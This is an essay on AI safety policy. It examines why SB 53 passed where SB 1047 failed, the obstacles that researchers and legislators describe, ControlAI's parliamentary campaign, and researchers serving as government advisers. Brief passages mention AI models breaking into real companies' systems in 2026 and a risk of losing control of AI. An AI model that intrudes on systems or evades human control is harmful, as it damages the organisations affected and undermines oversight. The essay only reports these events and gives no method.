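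The other explanation is that SB 53 passed because it required less. It does not ban the release of dangerous models, require a shutdown capability, impose a duty of care or create a new board. Some opponents objected even to the July version, which followed the report more closely, and legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

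SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047, which won over some companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and noted that it and other leading developers already did much of what the bill required. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet moved from opposing SB 1047 to opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it further.

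Both bills passed with comfortable majorities, so the legislature's votes can't explain the different outcomes. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 8. The governor's decision changed, and his stated reasons don't fully account for the change. SB 53 still covers only the largest models and still applies regardless of how people use them. If Newsom's first two objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

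Newsom could reply that he had objected to "stringent standards" based on size, and that publishing a document is a much lighter duty. This resembles Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude threshold can justify a light requirement. By 2025, experts he had chosen had also written a report accepting the use of thresholds. When he signed SB 53, he pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

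The smaller request therefore seems the better explanation for why the bill passed. The working group probably mattered more for its authority than for new ideas. Supporters quoted its report in favour of disclosure and whistleblower protection, while the California Chamber and its allies quoted it against the revenue threshold and against publishing details of vulnerabilities. The governor had demanded evidence, so he could sign a bill based on a report he had commissioned without appearing to reverse himself. Legislators never sent him the July version, which had audits and larger fines, so it's impossible to know whether he would have signed it.

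His September 2026 order suggests that events influenced him more than the report had. By then, AI models had broken into real companies' systems, and he was willing to bring back parts of SB 1047 that the working group's advice hadn't persuaded legislators to keep in SB 53.

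## What officials and researchers complain of, and whether better translation would help

Governor Newsom could wait for a report from leading academics, but most legislators have to rely on a few busy staffers and whoever asks for a meeting. Some of the people who met with them have published accounts of what they heard.

### Officials' complaints

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's briefings of British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for small tasks such as help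 with a speech.

MPs and peers had few people to ask for help. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Staffers often said they wanted to learn more about AI but lacked the time. Terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) were likely to confuse people, and many welcomed a meeting where they could ask "silly questions".

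Plain language wouldn't have removed every obstacle. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian assumed that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop the project. Both understood the words well enough, but the staffer doubted that AI could do much, and the parliamentarian trusted companies to control it.

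In Washington, congressional staffers usually asked for something in writing. An AI safety researcher held 50 to 70 meetings with them in May and June 2023, and many asked whether he had draft legislation. Halfway through, he started bringing a one-page summary of his regulatory ideas, and he later wished he had done so from the beginning. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, did write a model bill, and staffers often asked which Cabinet department would run the new office it proposed. Some staffers come to Samuel Hammond with only the instruction to "do something on AI." They need even more help, because their bosses haven't decided what they want.

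Officials also find it hard to know which experts to trust. Some British parliamentarians suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the dangers of AI to attract investment. Hammond told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on selling chips. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology companies often lobby them about AI's benefits, and Transformer reports that Congress also relies on company briefings for expertise. Kevin Kosar wants Congress to have an adviser who can help members understand "what they're not being told".

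Most of these accounts come from people promoting a cause or a remedy. García Martínez was recruiting supporters for a campaign, the researcher in Washington wanted staffers to take AI risks more seriously, and the Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to pass its bill. Hammond's think tank trains congressional staff in AI policy. None of them surveyed a random sample of officials, and people who agree to a meeting about AI risk may be unusually interested in the subject. But Reuel, Chim and colleagues, who weren't campaigning, heard the same complaint about time from people in policy roles.

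### Researchers' complaints

Nobody seems to have done a comparable interview study of AI safety researchers. The nearest is probably *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, for which Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who study how people experience threats to their security and privacy, such as surveillance and online harassment. Most of the researchers worked at universities in North America and Europe.

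Many researchers wanted their work to change something, but policy work took time and rarely helped their careers. They had little training in writing for officials or in how regulators work. Graduate students, who often led the studies, usually left after publication, so nobody remained to pursue the recommendations.

They also seldom found out whether anyone had used their advice. One researcher had recommended in a paper that a certain kind of service match its users by gender. A major platform introduced a similar feature the next year, but the researcher couldn't tell whether the paper had influenced it. That example involves a company, but Usman and colleagues say their field has no standard way of reporting whether anyone took up a study's recommendations. Researchers also can't easily improve a proposal if they never learn why an official rejected it.

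Some interviewees also blamed their own field, saying that papers often end with generic calls for more transparency and ignore the reasons a platform might refuse, such as cost. One would have been more willing to write concrete recommendations if practitioners had a formal way to respond.

The interviews rely on what researchers remembered and chose to tell colleagues, and Usman and colleagues recruited some participants through personal connections. AI safety researchers may also have an easier time, since governments have founded institutes to do their kind of work.

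Researchers do have reason to feel ignored. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone weren't enough to make companies act. Researchers can also see both sides of a dispute pick out the findings that suit them, as happened with the California governor's expert report.

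### What it would mean for translation to be the bottleneck

Officials want someone to explain a finding and hand them a draft, but universities don't reward researchers for doing either. Together, these complaints could suggest that the main obstacle is translation, meaning putting a finding into plain language and turning it into an option officials can act on.

Some evidence supports this view. The staffers asked for draft bills, and *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* attributes the AI safety community's influence to its practical proposals. In an online debate about the 2023 meetings, one participant recalled an AI safety advocate who had been gaining influence in the US government but left because the field had so few specific requests to make.

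But officials can sincerely complain about jargon and still reject a proposal written in perfect English. Suppose a measure becomes law only if a usable draft exists, a leader with the power to advance it wants to, and no opponent blocks it. If the chances of these are 90%, 20% and 30%, the chance of a law is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 5.4%.

Perfect drafting would raise an idea's chance of becoming law from 5.4% to only 6%, while doubling the chance of a willing leader would raise it to 10.8%. If instead only one idea in ten had a usable draft, drafting them all would produce ten times as many laws. The numbers are invented, and the three chances aren't independent, since a good draft can win over a hesitant leader. But the example illustrates the dispute, in which everyone wants better drafts but disagrees about which of the three chances is smallest.

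### Too few people to promote existing ideas

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argues that the field already has more good ideas than it can use. In 2025 he estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He says this leaves many policies "orphaned", with nobody taking them to people who have the power to adopt them.

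Green-Lowe lists eleven such proposals. In 2020, for example, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing any enormous future profits, with brackets like those of an income tax. Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted the clause for a company's charter or asked a company to adopt it. Other researchers had proposed that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for meeting to agree on safety standards, but he knew of no draft letter for an official to sign.

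Green-Lowe wants funders to move money from research to advocacy. He ran an advocacy group, so he had an interest in that conclusion. The staffing figures are his own estimates.

His list also supports the translation view, perhaps more than he intended, because most of the eleven ideas are unfinished. His group wanted to require frontier developers to carry insurance, but it never satisfactorily settled the minimum amount, the deductible or which harms a policy would cover. An advocate who took that idea to Congress would soon face unanswered questions. Green-Lowe advises researchers to draft the bill themselves or to write a paper that includes a budget, a staff estimate and where in government the new office would sit. His group learned the value of such detail when choosing a department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the obvious candidate, told the group that it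 didn't want to enforce AI safety rules, and academic papers rarely contain that kind of information.

One reader objected that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some that look promising will turn out to be useless or harmful. The reader thought only about a third of the list was clearly good. Making it easier for foreign AI researchers to work in the United States, for instance, might also make espionage easier. Green-Lowe accepted that some filtering is sensible, but complained that the field spends most of its effort on general discussion and has no process for choosing a few ideas and pursuing them.

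Some ideas have found plenty of promoters since he wrote. In September 2026, Congress had several bills on frontier AI. All had sponsors and some had company backing, but Congress passed none of them before the election. A shortage of advocates can't explain why those bills didn't pass, though it may well explain why nobody has heard of the antitrust letter.

### Officials who don't yet believe the warnings

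In a mid-2026 essay, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, blames a lack of political will. In this view, most decision makers have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI, so they have no reason to spend money or make enemies over it. By then, forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, but by the essay's count only about three had gone much further, for example by introducing a bill.

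The essay's most persuasive evidence concerns cheap measures that people have understood for years. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could check who is ordering what, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan supported such screening, but according to the essay, it still wasn't compulsory a year later. California has since passed a law requiring it. Poor translation can't explain so long a delay, because the request was already clear. Disbelief may not explain it either, since officials had endorsed screening without making it compulsory.

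The essay also blames advocates for hiding what they think. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks. They hoped officials would keep reading if nothing in it sounded extreme. CeSIA declined to sign. Its staff searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found that fewer than 1% discussed risks to humanity's survival. About 7% raised loss of control more broadly. The search matched exact phrases, so it may have missed some.

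Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, similarly argues that governments won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until decision makers deeply understand the danger. ControlAI and CeSIA both spend much of their time informing decision makers, and the essay advises readers to discount its argument for that reason.

Some officials have heard the warnings and rejected them. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, has reported that people in some international policy circles dismiss talk of "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. More meetings might not change their minds, at least if Americans hold them. Officials can also take one risk seriously but not another. The head of CeSIA found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped persuade ministers' advisers to worry about cyberattacks, but their concern didn't extend to other risks, and some asked whether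 Mythos was just hype.

Belief has probably spread since the essay appeared, after the summer's break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the new Congress will be a fairly good test. If it passes a strong law in 2027 using drafts that existed in 2026, that would suggest drafting wasn't the main obstacle.

### Organised interests

Perhaps officials understand the proposals and believe the warnings, but companies with a lot to lose persuade them to do less. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

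Congress once paid for independent advice on technology from its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years. A board of legislators from both parties approved them. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in the 1990s, or about $45 million in today's money, a little less than those four companies spent on lobbying. Zach Graves of Hammond's think tank expects an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Kosar says Congress could easily afford to rebuild such capacity, but voters often think it already has too many staff.

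British ministers meet companies about AI far more often than they meet anyone else. An assessment of ControlAI, co-written by lgonza, counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and one was with academics.

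Meetings are part of a minister's job, so a count of them doesn't show that anyone changed a decision. A minister who wants economic growth might seek out AI companies and might have reached the same conclusions without them. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports concern among parliamentarians that industry lobbying and American pressure are making ministers too cautious, but those parliamentarians were campaigning for regulation.

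There is better evidence that money buys access. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Offices told that the visitors were political donors offered a meeting with a senior person more than three times as often as offices told only that the visitors were constituents. Access determines whose explanation a legislator hears, though it doesn't guarantee the legislator's vote.

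Companies also disagree with one another, as they did over SB 53 and California's auditing laws. The explanation therefore best fits particular clauses that cost companies money, such as the audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 when they narrowed the bill to answer opponents. Researchers could not have kept the audits in the bill by explaining them more clearly.

### Measures that serve another goal

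If officials don't care about AI safety, or face strong opposition to it, an adviser can look for a measure they want for other reasons. Whittlestone recommends this as one of several approaches, and gives three examples, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Governments could fund technology that protects people from AI-related dangers. AI tools that speed up vaccine development, for example, would also appeal to a minister interested in economic growth. Governments could build up their ability to monitor what AI systems can do, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, which helps them spot useful applications as well as threats. They could also prepare for crises such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks on power or water systems, which would be expensive for any government,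 whatever its views on extinction.

Whittlestone insists that the other benefit must be genuine. An official who later discovers that growth was only a pretext will probably stop trusting the adviser. Alongside this approach, Whittlestone recommends arguing for AI safety directly and drafting stronger measures for when governments want them.

The head of CeSIA accepts that promoting safety measures for their other benefits can sometimes succeed quickly, but warns that a recommendation is easily undone if nobody in government knows the reason for it. If ministers fund model testing mainly to help British companies find new products, a later minister could keep the product work and cut the tests for loss of control. The approach suits testing, vaccines and crisis planning, which serve several goals, but it is harder to apply to a rule that stops a company from releasing a profitable model,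 because such a rule has few uses other than safety.

Advocates differ on how openly to discuss extreme risks in a first meeting. The researcher who met congressional staffers in 2023 usually listed loss of control among other threats without emphasising it. He has since concluded that officials are more willing to hear about sudden jumps in AI capabilities than they used to be. García Martínez raised extinction directly, but began with the 2023 statement by scientists and company leaders and let parliamentarians read the signatories' names. Nobody has compared the two approaches on similar officials.

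### ControlAI's record as a test

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is a partial test of these explanations, because it won support before supporters had a detailed law to back. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed had signed the campaign's statement. By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatories, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

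The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems. It doesn't specify who would regulate them, under what power or at what cost. Lawmakers will evidently express concern in public without having an actionable option. But ControlAI had separately done some of the legal work. Its *Campaign Statement* page reports that it prepared a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

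lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied some of the data and could comment on a draft. They disclose the conflict of interest, but their assessment is not really an outside evaluation.

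The last two columns below also give a less favorable comparison, calculated from its totals and each campaign's estimated number of staff working on Parliament.

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Per month | Per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5½ years | 3.7 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
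| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3½ years | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

ControlAI did well, especially since it started with no parliamentary contacts and an unfamiliar subject. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gathered signatures faster, with many more staff, and Zero Hour may have been just as efficient. The signatures also required different levels of commitment, since the Big Ask's supporters signed a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little, while ControlAI's signed a warning about extinction.

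The number of signatures a campaign collects is a poor guide to whether it leads to a law. The Big Ask helped to produce the Climate Change Act of 2008. Zero Hour has twice as many signatures as ControlAI, but its bill hasn't become law. The governments of the day may explain the different outcomes of the two climate campaigns as much as the campaigns themselves do.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 125. Signing doesn't require a politician to vote, spend money or oppose their party. About 46 of the signatories were MPs, roughly 7% of the House of Commons. The reported success rate of 48.5% covers only politicians who hadn't signed before their meeting. Applied to the campaign's 160 or so meetings, that rate would account for about 78 signatures, so dozens more probably came from people who signed before a meeting or without one.

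It's also unclear how much a briefing changes anyone's mind. The head of CeSIA cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. ControlAI's 45-minute briefings might be far more persuasive, but it's more likely that many of the politicians who signed were already uneasy about AI and the meeting gave them a reason to say so. The campaign would still be useful in that case, but more for finding support than for creating it.

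### From signatures to a bill

Some supporters have gone further than signing. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This was much closer to something officials could act on, because it named the minister, defined the emergency and attached the power to a bill already before Parliament. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, but by early May the Commons hadn't considered it.

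In September, Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament has so little time for them. Government backing therefore matters a great deal. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that it wasn't the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

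The campaign had a draft bill, a sponsor and dozens of supporters but still couldn't get the government to act. This counts against poor translation being the main obstacle, at least for a ban, but doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that couldn't agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address, which suggests a lack of shared belief. But ministers also meet AI companies several times a week, while the assessment could document only about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI. Ministers might also have thought the ban was a bad idea, since a company would need to know which systems count as superintelligent.

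The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that one of the campaign's signatories would lead the first Commons debate on the subject. Debates can change what ministers believe, but they don't oblige ministers to act.

### Facts that would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes predictions that someone could check, mostly with records that already exist.

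| Main obstacle | What we should find if this is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor translation | Officials act more often on a finding when it comes with a draft measure | Well-drafted measures stall as often as vague ones |
| Too few advocates | Finished proposals move forward once someone is paid to promote them | Heavily promoted proposals stall too |
| Lack of belief | Officials who come to accept the risk later vote, spend or sponsor bills accordingly | Officials who accept the risk still avoid costly measures |
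| Organised interests | A clause's survival depends on whether powerful companies oppose it | Legislatures often pass costly rules over united company opposition |

ControlAI would benefit most from knowing what its signatories do when support is politically risky. A researcher could compare how signatories and similar non-signatories vote on an AI amendment that their own party opposes. Even then, signatories might vote differently because of views they held before the briefing. A better test would be to choose at random which politicians to brief first, then compare the two groups before briefing the rest. ControlAI approaches lawmakers by cold outreach, so it could do this at little extra cost.

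The translation view would be just as easy to test. Congress has 535 voting members, so researchers could send about 267 offices an ordinary summary of a finding and send another 267 the same finding with a draft measure, an estimated cost and a named agency. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second asked for a follow-up meeting, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

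√(0.1 × 0.9/267 + 0.2 × 0.8/267) ≈ 3.1 points.

A gap of more than three standard errors would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Kalla and Broockman's experiment shows that congressional offices will respond to requests of this kind. A follow-up meeting is only an early step toward a law, so the researchers would need to track the offices for at least one full Congress and count the bills and amendments from each group.

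## What researchers changed when they became policy advisers

Some researchers have gone to work for officials instead of sending them findings. Because they have done both jobs, their accounts are some of the best evidence on how the two differ. But "effective" can mean several things for an adviser: getting a bill introduced, getting a law passed, changing the wording of a rule, or giving an official a fact that alters a decision. Bills and laws leave public records, but talking a senator out of a bad clause usually doesn't, even if it does more good.

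The number of AI laws can also mislead. Jones (2024), in *The US Congress is taking on AI*, reported that Congress had passed 23 AI-related bills into law since 2016, many more than any other country. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, concludes that the United States has almost no federal AI regulation. Both can be right, because the AI provisions that became law in 2023 and 2024 were small parts of much larger bills, and none of them specified how developers should make a model safe. They included a pilot programme for refuelling aircraft, a prize competition for watermarking and a study of AI in nuclear inspections.

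Advisers whose work came to nothing also have less reason to give talks about it, so success stories are probably overrepresented. Even a true story can't show what would have happened without the adviser, since another staffer might have written the same bill.

### Kiri Wagstaff's literacy bill

Kiri Wagstaff spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration and helped operate a Mars rover. She was teaching computer science at Oregon State University in August 2023, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) was hurriedly recruiting AI experts for the Senate. The AAAS chose six of 130 applicants, according to Oregon State University. Wagstaff flew to Washington 15 days after her interview.

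Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists the fellows' employers as the Senate Banking Committee and Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds. Wagstaff worked for Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former astronaut. Besides writing a new AI bill, she assessed other people's bills, attended hearings, asked agencies what they needed, trained the office's staff to use AI, and worked on aviation and space.

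*What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes how that bill came about. Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly chose which ones to pursue. One was consumer AI literacy, or helping people understand what AI can and can't do. The problem was easy to explain with an example. In 2023, some lawyers gave a court a filing full of invented cases, and their firm said it hadn't believed a piece of technology could make them up.

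Wagstaff had written research papers and proposals but never a bill, so she used a guide she calls indispensable and worked with Kelly's legislative director, general counsel and other aides. Their draft, the Consumers LEARN AI Act, required the Commerce Secretary to write a national literacy strategy, run a campaign in several languages and publish guidance on particular uses of AI, such as personal finance and health advice. The draft borrowed from financial education, for which the government already had a commission, set up in 2003, and a consumer website. The website did not cover AI.

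The idea's resemblance to an existing programme probably helped it in the Senate, because officials could see roughly what the Commerce Department would have to do. A machine-learning reviewer might have complained that the idea wasn't new.

The bill also needed a Republican to lead it with Kelly, ideally one on the Commerce Committee, which would decide whether the bill advanced. One office replied that Kelly wasn't on that committee. Others were busy with a different AI topic, or might sign on later but didn't want to lead. One asked, "Can you make it cost $0?" In the replies Wagstaff lists, no office questioned whether people misunderstand AI, so better evidence of the problem wouldn't have persuaded them.

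Rounds eventually agreed. He had helped Chuck Schumer run the AI Insight Forums, so he was already interested in the subject, and his office had its own AAAS fellow. He and Kelly introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff arrived and a month before her fellowship ended. A House version followed in September, but neither chamber passed the bill before that Congress ended.

### Where the bill went next

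A competing bill from Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz, for a one-year literacy campaign, got further. The Commerce Committee sent the full Senate a report on it in December 2024, according to GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*. In May 2025 all four senators introduced a combined bill under the Young and Schatz title. It kept Wagstaff's guidance on particular uses and extended the campaign to five years, but it dropped the national strategy and provided no money, which more or less met an earlier request for a cost of $0.

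The combined bill names an actor, an action and a deadline. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, the Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to start the campaign and would have to measure its results and report to Congress every year. The bill imposes no duty on AI companies and has two sponsors from each party.

Even so, the bill has made little progress. Representative Nanette Barragán introduced a House version in January 2026, but in June LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB1699* still showed no Senate action since the bill was referred to committee. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If a cheap bill with supporters in both parties can wait this long, careful drafting won't be enough to pass one that lets the government block a company's product.

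By the other definitions of success, Wagstaff did well. She got a bill introduced in less than a year, in a job she had never done before. The bill gave the senators who rewrote it a starting point, and parts of it survived her departure.

### What Serena Booth took away

Serena Booth was in the same group of fellows but drew different lessons. She talks more about existing law and the agencies that enforce it, whereas Wagstaff talks mostly about procedure and people, such as how an idea becomes a bill and who has to agree to it. Besides the credit and mortgage examples, Booth covers the Fair Credit Reporting Act, financial privacy laws, and how the Federal Trade Commission's work on deceptive practices could apply to AI.

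Their jobs explain much of the difference. A senator's personal office works on whatever the senator cares about, and Kelly wanted a bill of his own. The Banking Committee oversees several regulators, so an adviser there spends more time asking what each can already do. A researcher joining a committee should probably read the statutes it oversees first, while one joining a personal office should find out what the member has promised voters.

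The year also changed Booth's research. She now runs a group at Brown University that studies how to specify, inspect and govern the behaviour of AI systems, and she argues that governing them requires knowledge of subjects like government procurement and tort law. She has since argued in a position paper that strong consumer protection law is a defence for AI safety. Wagstaff advises Oregon State's libraries on AI. The university now has a centre that teaches students and staff about AI, much as the bill would do nationwide.

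Both women told these stories to researchers they were encouraging to get involved in policy, which may have led them to spend less time on the dull and frustrating parts. The other four fellows might also remember the year differently.

### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball was a policy writer, not a technical researcher, when he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025. In about four months there, he drafted most of the administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview after he left, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he describes problems that Wagstaff would recognise. This suggests that technical researchers don't struggle in government only because they are technical.

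Ball's office had, by his estimate, 25 or 30 people. It controlled no agency's budget and couldn't order an agency to do anything. Its main advantage was that the White House had given it the job of writing the plan. When two agencies asked for conflicting changes, the person writing the document chose between them. Ball had that role, known in government as "holding the pen", for most of the process.

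He thinks most government strategies stop after saying that AI will bring benefits and risks. For each of several dozen objectives, he wrote a short explanation and then two to six actions that federal agencies could take without waiting for Congress, using the legal powers and money they already had. The plan made more than 90 recommendations.

That rule also excluded measures that would need a new statute, as a power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model probably would. Including only what agencies can do now makes a document easier to use, but it favours measures that existing law happens to allow.

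Ball then needed clearance, meaning each agency's approval of the text. He sent each agency only the paragraph and recommendations that named it or affected its work, along with the other recommendations under the same objective. The Commerce Department saw nearly everything because so much of the plan involved it. Ball compares the result to 20 or perhaps 40 separate negotiations running at once. Offices inside the White House saw the full plan about a month ahead. The agencies got it at the end, and even then he asked them to approve only their own parts.

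This saved time and reduced the risk of leaks. It also gave agencies little chance to object to how the parts fitted together, or to spot problems in sections that Ball hadn't realised concerned them. He used AI models to predict objections before he sent the text out, which may have helped him prepare, but a model has no information about a staffing problem or an old dispute that nobody has written down.

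About three-quarters of the plan's final text existed by late April. Ball spent most of the next two and a half months persuading agencies to accept it. He often visited them in person, as an earlier guest on the same interview series had advised him to do, and found this enormously useful. By the time the plan came out, he says, no agency's leaders were surprised by their part in it.

Ball could write so quickly because he had done most of the research before he took the job. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop policy ideas, and that people have to arrive with them "fully baked". He estimates that the chief of staff plans about ten days ahead. Ball himself sometimes had two hours to approve recommendations from elsewhere in government, and was given none of the background.

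Where Ball lacked a finished idea, the plan was vaguer or left the topic out. He wanted a section on agriculture but didn't have enough proposals he believed in. The plan recommended only exploring ways to track where advanced chips are, so that the government could tell if someone had smuggled them to China. Ball says he isn't technical enough to know whether tracking is feasible or would create a new security hole. An engineer who had already tested a tracking method could have helped him write a stronger recommendation.

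Ball did read outside advice. The White House received a little over 10,000 public comments on the plan, and he says a small number were extremely useful, including specific proposals on electricity for data centres. A researcher might do better with a consultation that draws fewer comments, such as the one on the White House's separate plan for AI research and development, which received only 350, according to Wagstaff.

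### From a recommendation to action

The Action Plan could only say what agencies should do, and Ball says the hard part is putting it into practice. He found that agencies tend to carry out the parts of executive orders that have deadlines. An event works even better, because nobody wants the president to announce something that isn't ready. For a new military drone-testing site, he suggests scheduling a visit by the defence secretary so that the agency has a date to work towards.

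Ball reports that agencies were soon citing the plan to justify their own projects. But he gave the interview only weeks after leaving, and some of those projects may have started before the plan. The plan's support also wasn't enough to make DNA screening compulsory within a year.

Ball said he left because he thought his strength was communication and the next stage needed people who knew how to work within the bureaucracy. For example, the plan asked the intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese AI laboratories, which would take someone with contacts in those agencies and years of their trust. Ball knew how language models work but had barely worked with the agencies. Other technical researchers could easily assume, mistakenly, that the person who understands a problem best should also be in charge of solving it.

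Venkatasubramanian (2023), a computer scientist at Brown, helped develop the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a White House adviser. The Blueprint set out five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. Like the Action Plan, it bound nobody. But the Action Plan named agencies for particular tasks, whereas the Blueprint addressed its principles to almost everyone. The technical adviser helped write the more general document, so technical knowledge alone evidently doesn't make a text specific. The two administrations had also asked for different things, which may explain the contrast more than either man's background does.

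### The academics who drafted the EU's code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and the European Commission wanted a code of practice explaining how to meet them. It appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to chair or vice-chair the groups drafting it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, who both study how to evaluate AI models, were vice-chairs of other groups.

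The Act had already listed the duties and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code, so these researchers didn't have to look for a legal basis. They couldn't add a duty that the Act didn't support, however strong the evidence for it. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, and the researchers had to answer comments from companies, campaigners, other academics and governments.

Their first draft of the code, in November 2024, contained many general principles and open questions. Researchers naturally start this way, but a company can't comply with an open question. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, late but about three weeks before the duties began. Its safety and security chapter had ten commitments, each divided into measures that a company could carry out and the Commission could check.

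Some of the code's measures allow for gaps in the field. Developers of the riskiest models generally have to bring in independent evaluators, but there is an exception for developers that searched early and still can't find a qualified one. Without this exception, which critics can call a loophole, the code might have required something that some companies couldn't buy. California later faced that difficulty with its AI auditors.

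The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Most leading developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It's hard to know how much of the final wording came from the chairs, the Commission's lawyers or companies' comments. Still, the drafts show a group of researchers producing a text that a regulator could use. They had a statute to work from, a deadline and months of criticism from the people who would have to comply.

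### Researchers on the British payroll

Britain hired technical staff directly. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, reported in September 2023 that the technology department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived that June. Within 11 weeks, he wrote, the taskforce's combined experience in frontier AI research had grown from three years to 50. According to Transformer, the government exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits to attract such staff.

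These researchers had less to change than Wagstaff did. They still ran experiments and wrote papers. The main difference was that the government chose the questions, and a government testing a model wants to know about dangers to the public before the model is released. The institute has also published its testing software, which outside researchers can use.

The institute isn't a regulator, and its staff can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in their tests. Hiring researchers gave ministers better information but no new powers. The institute is therefore a good example of researchers informing decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether they can write rules.

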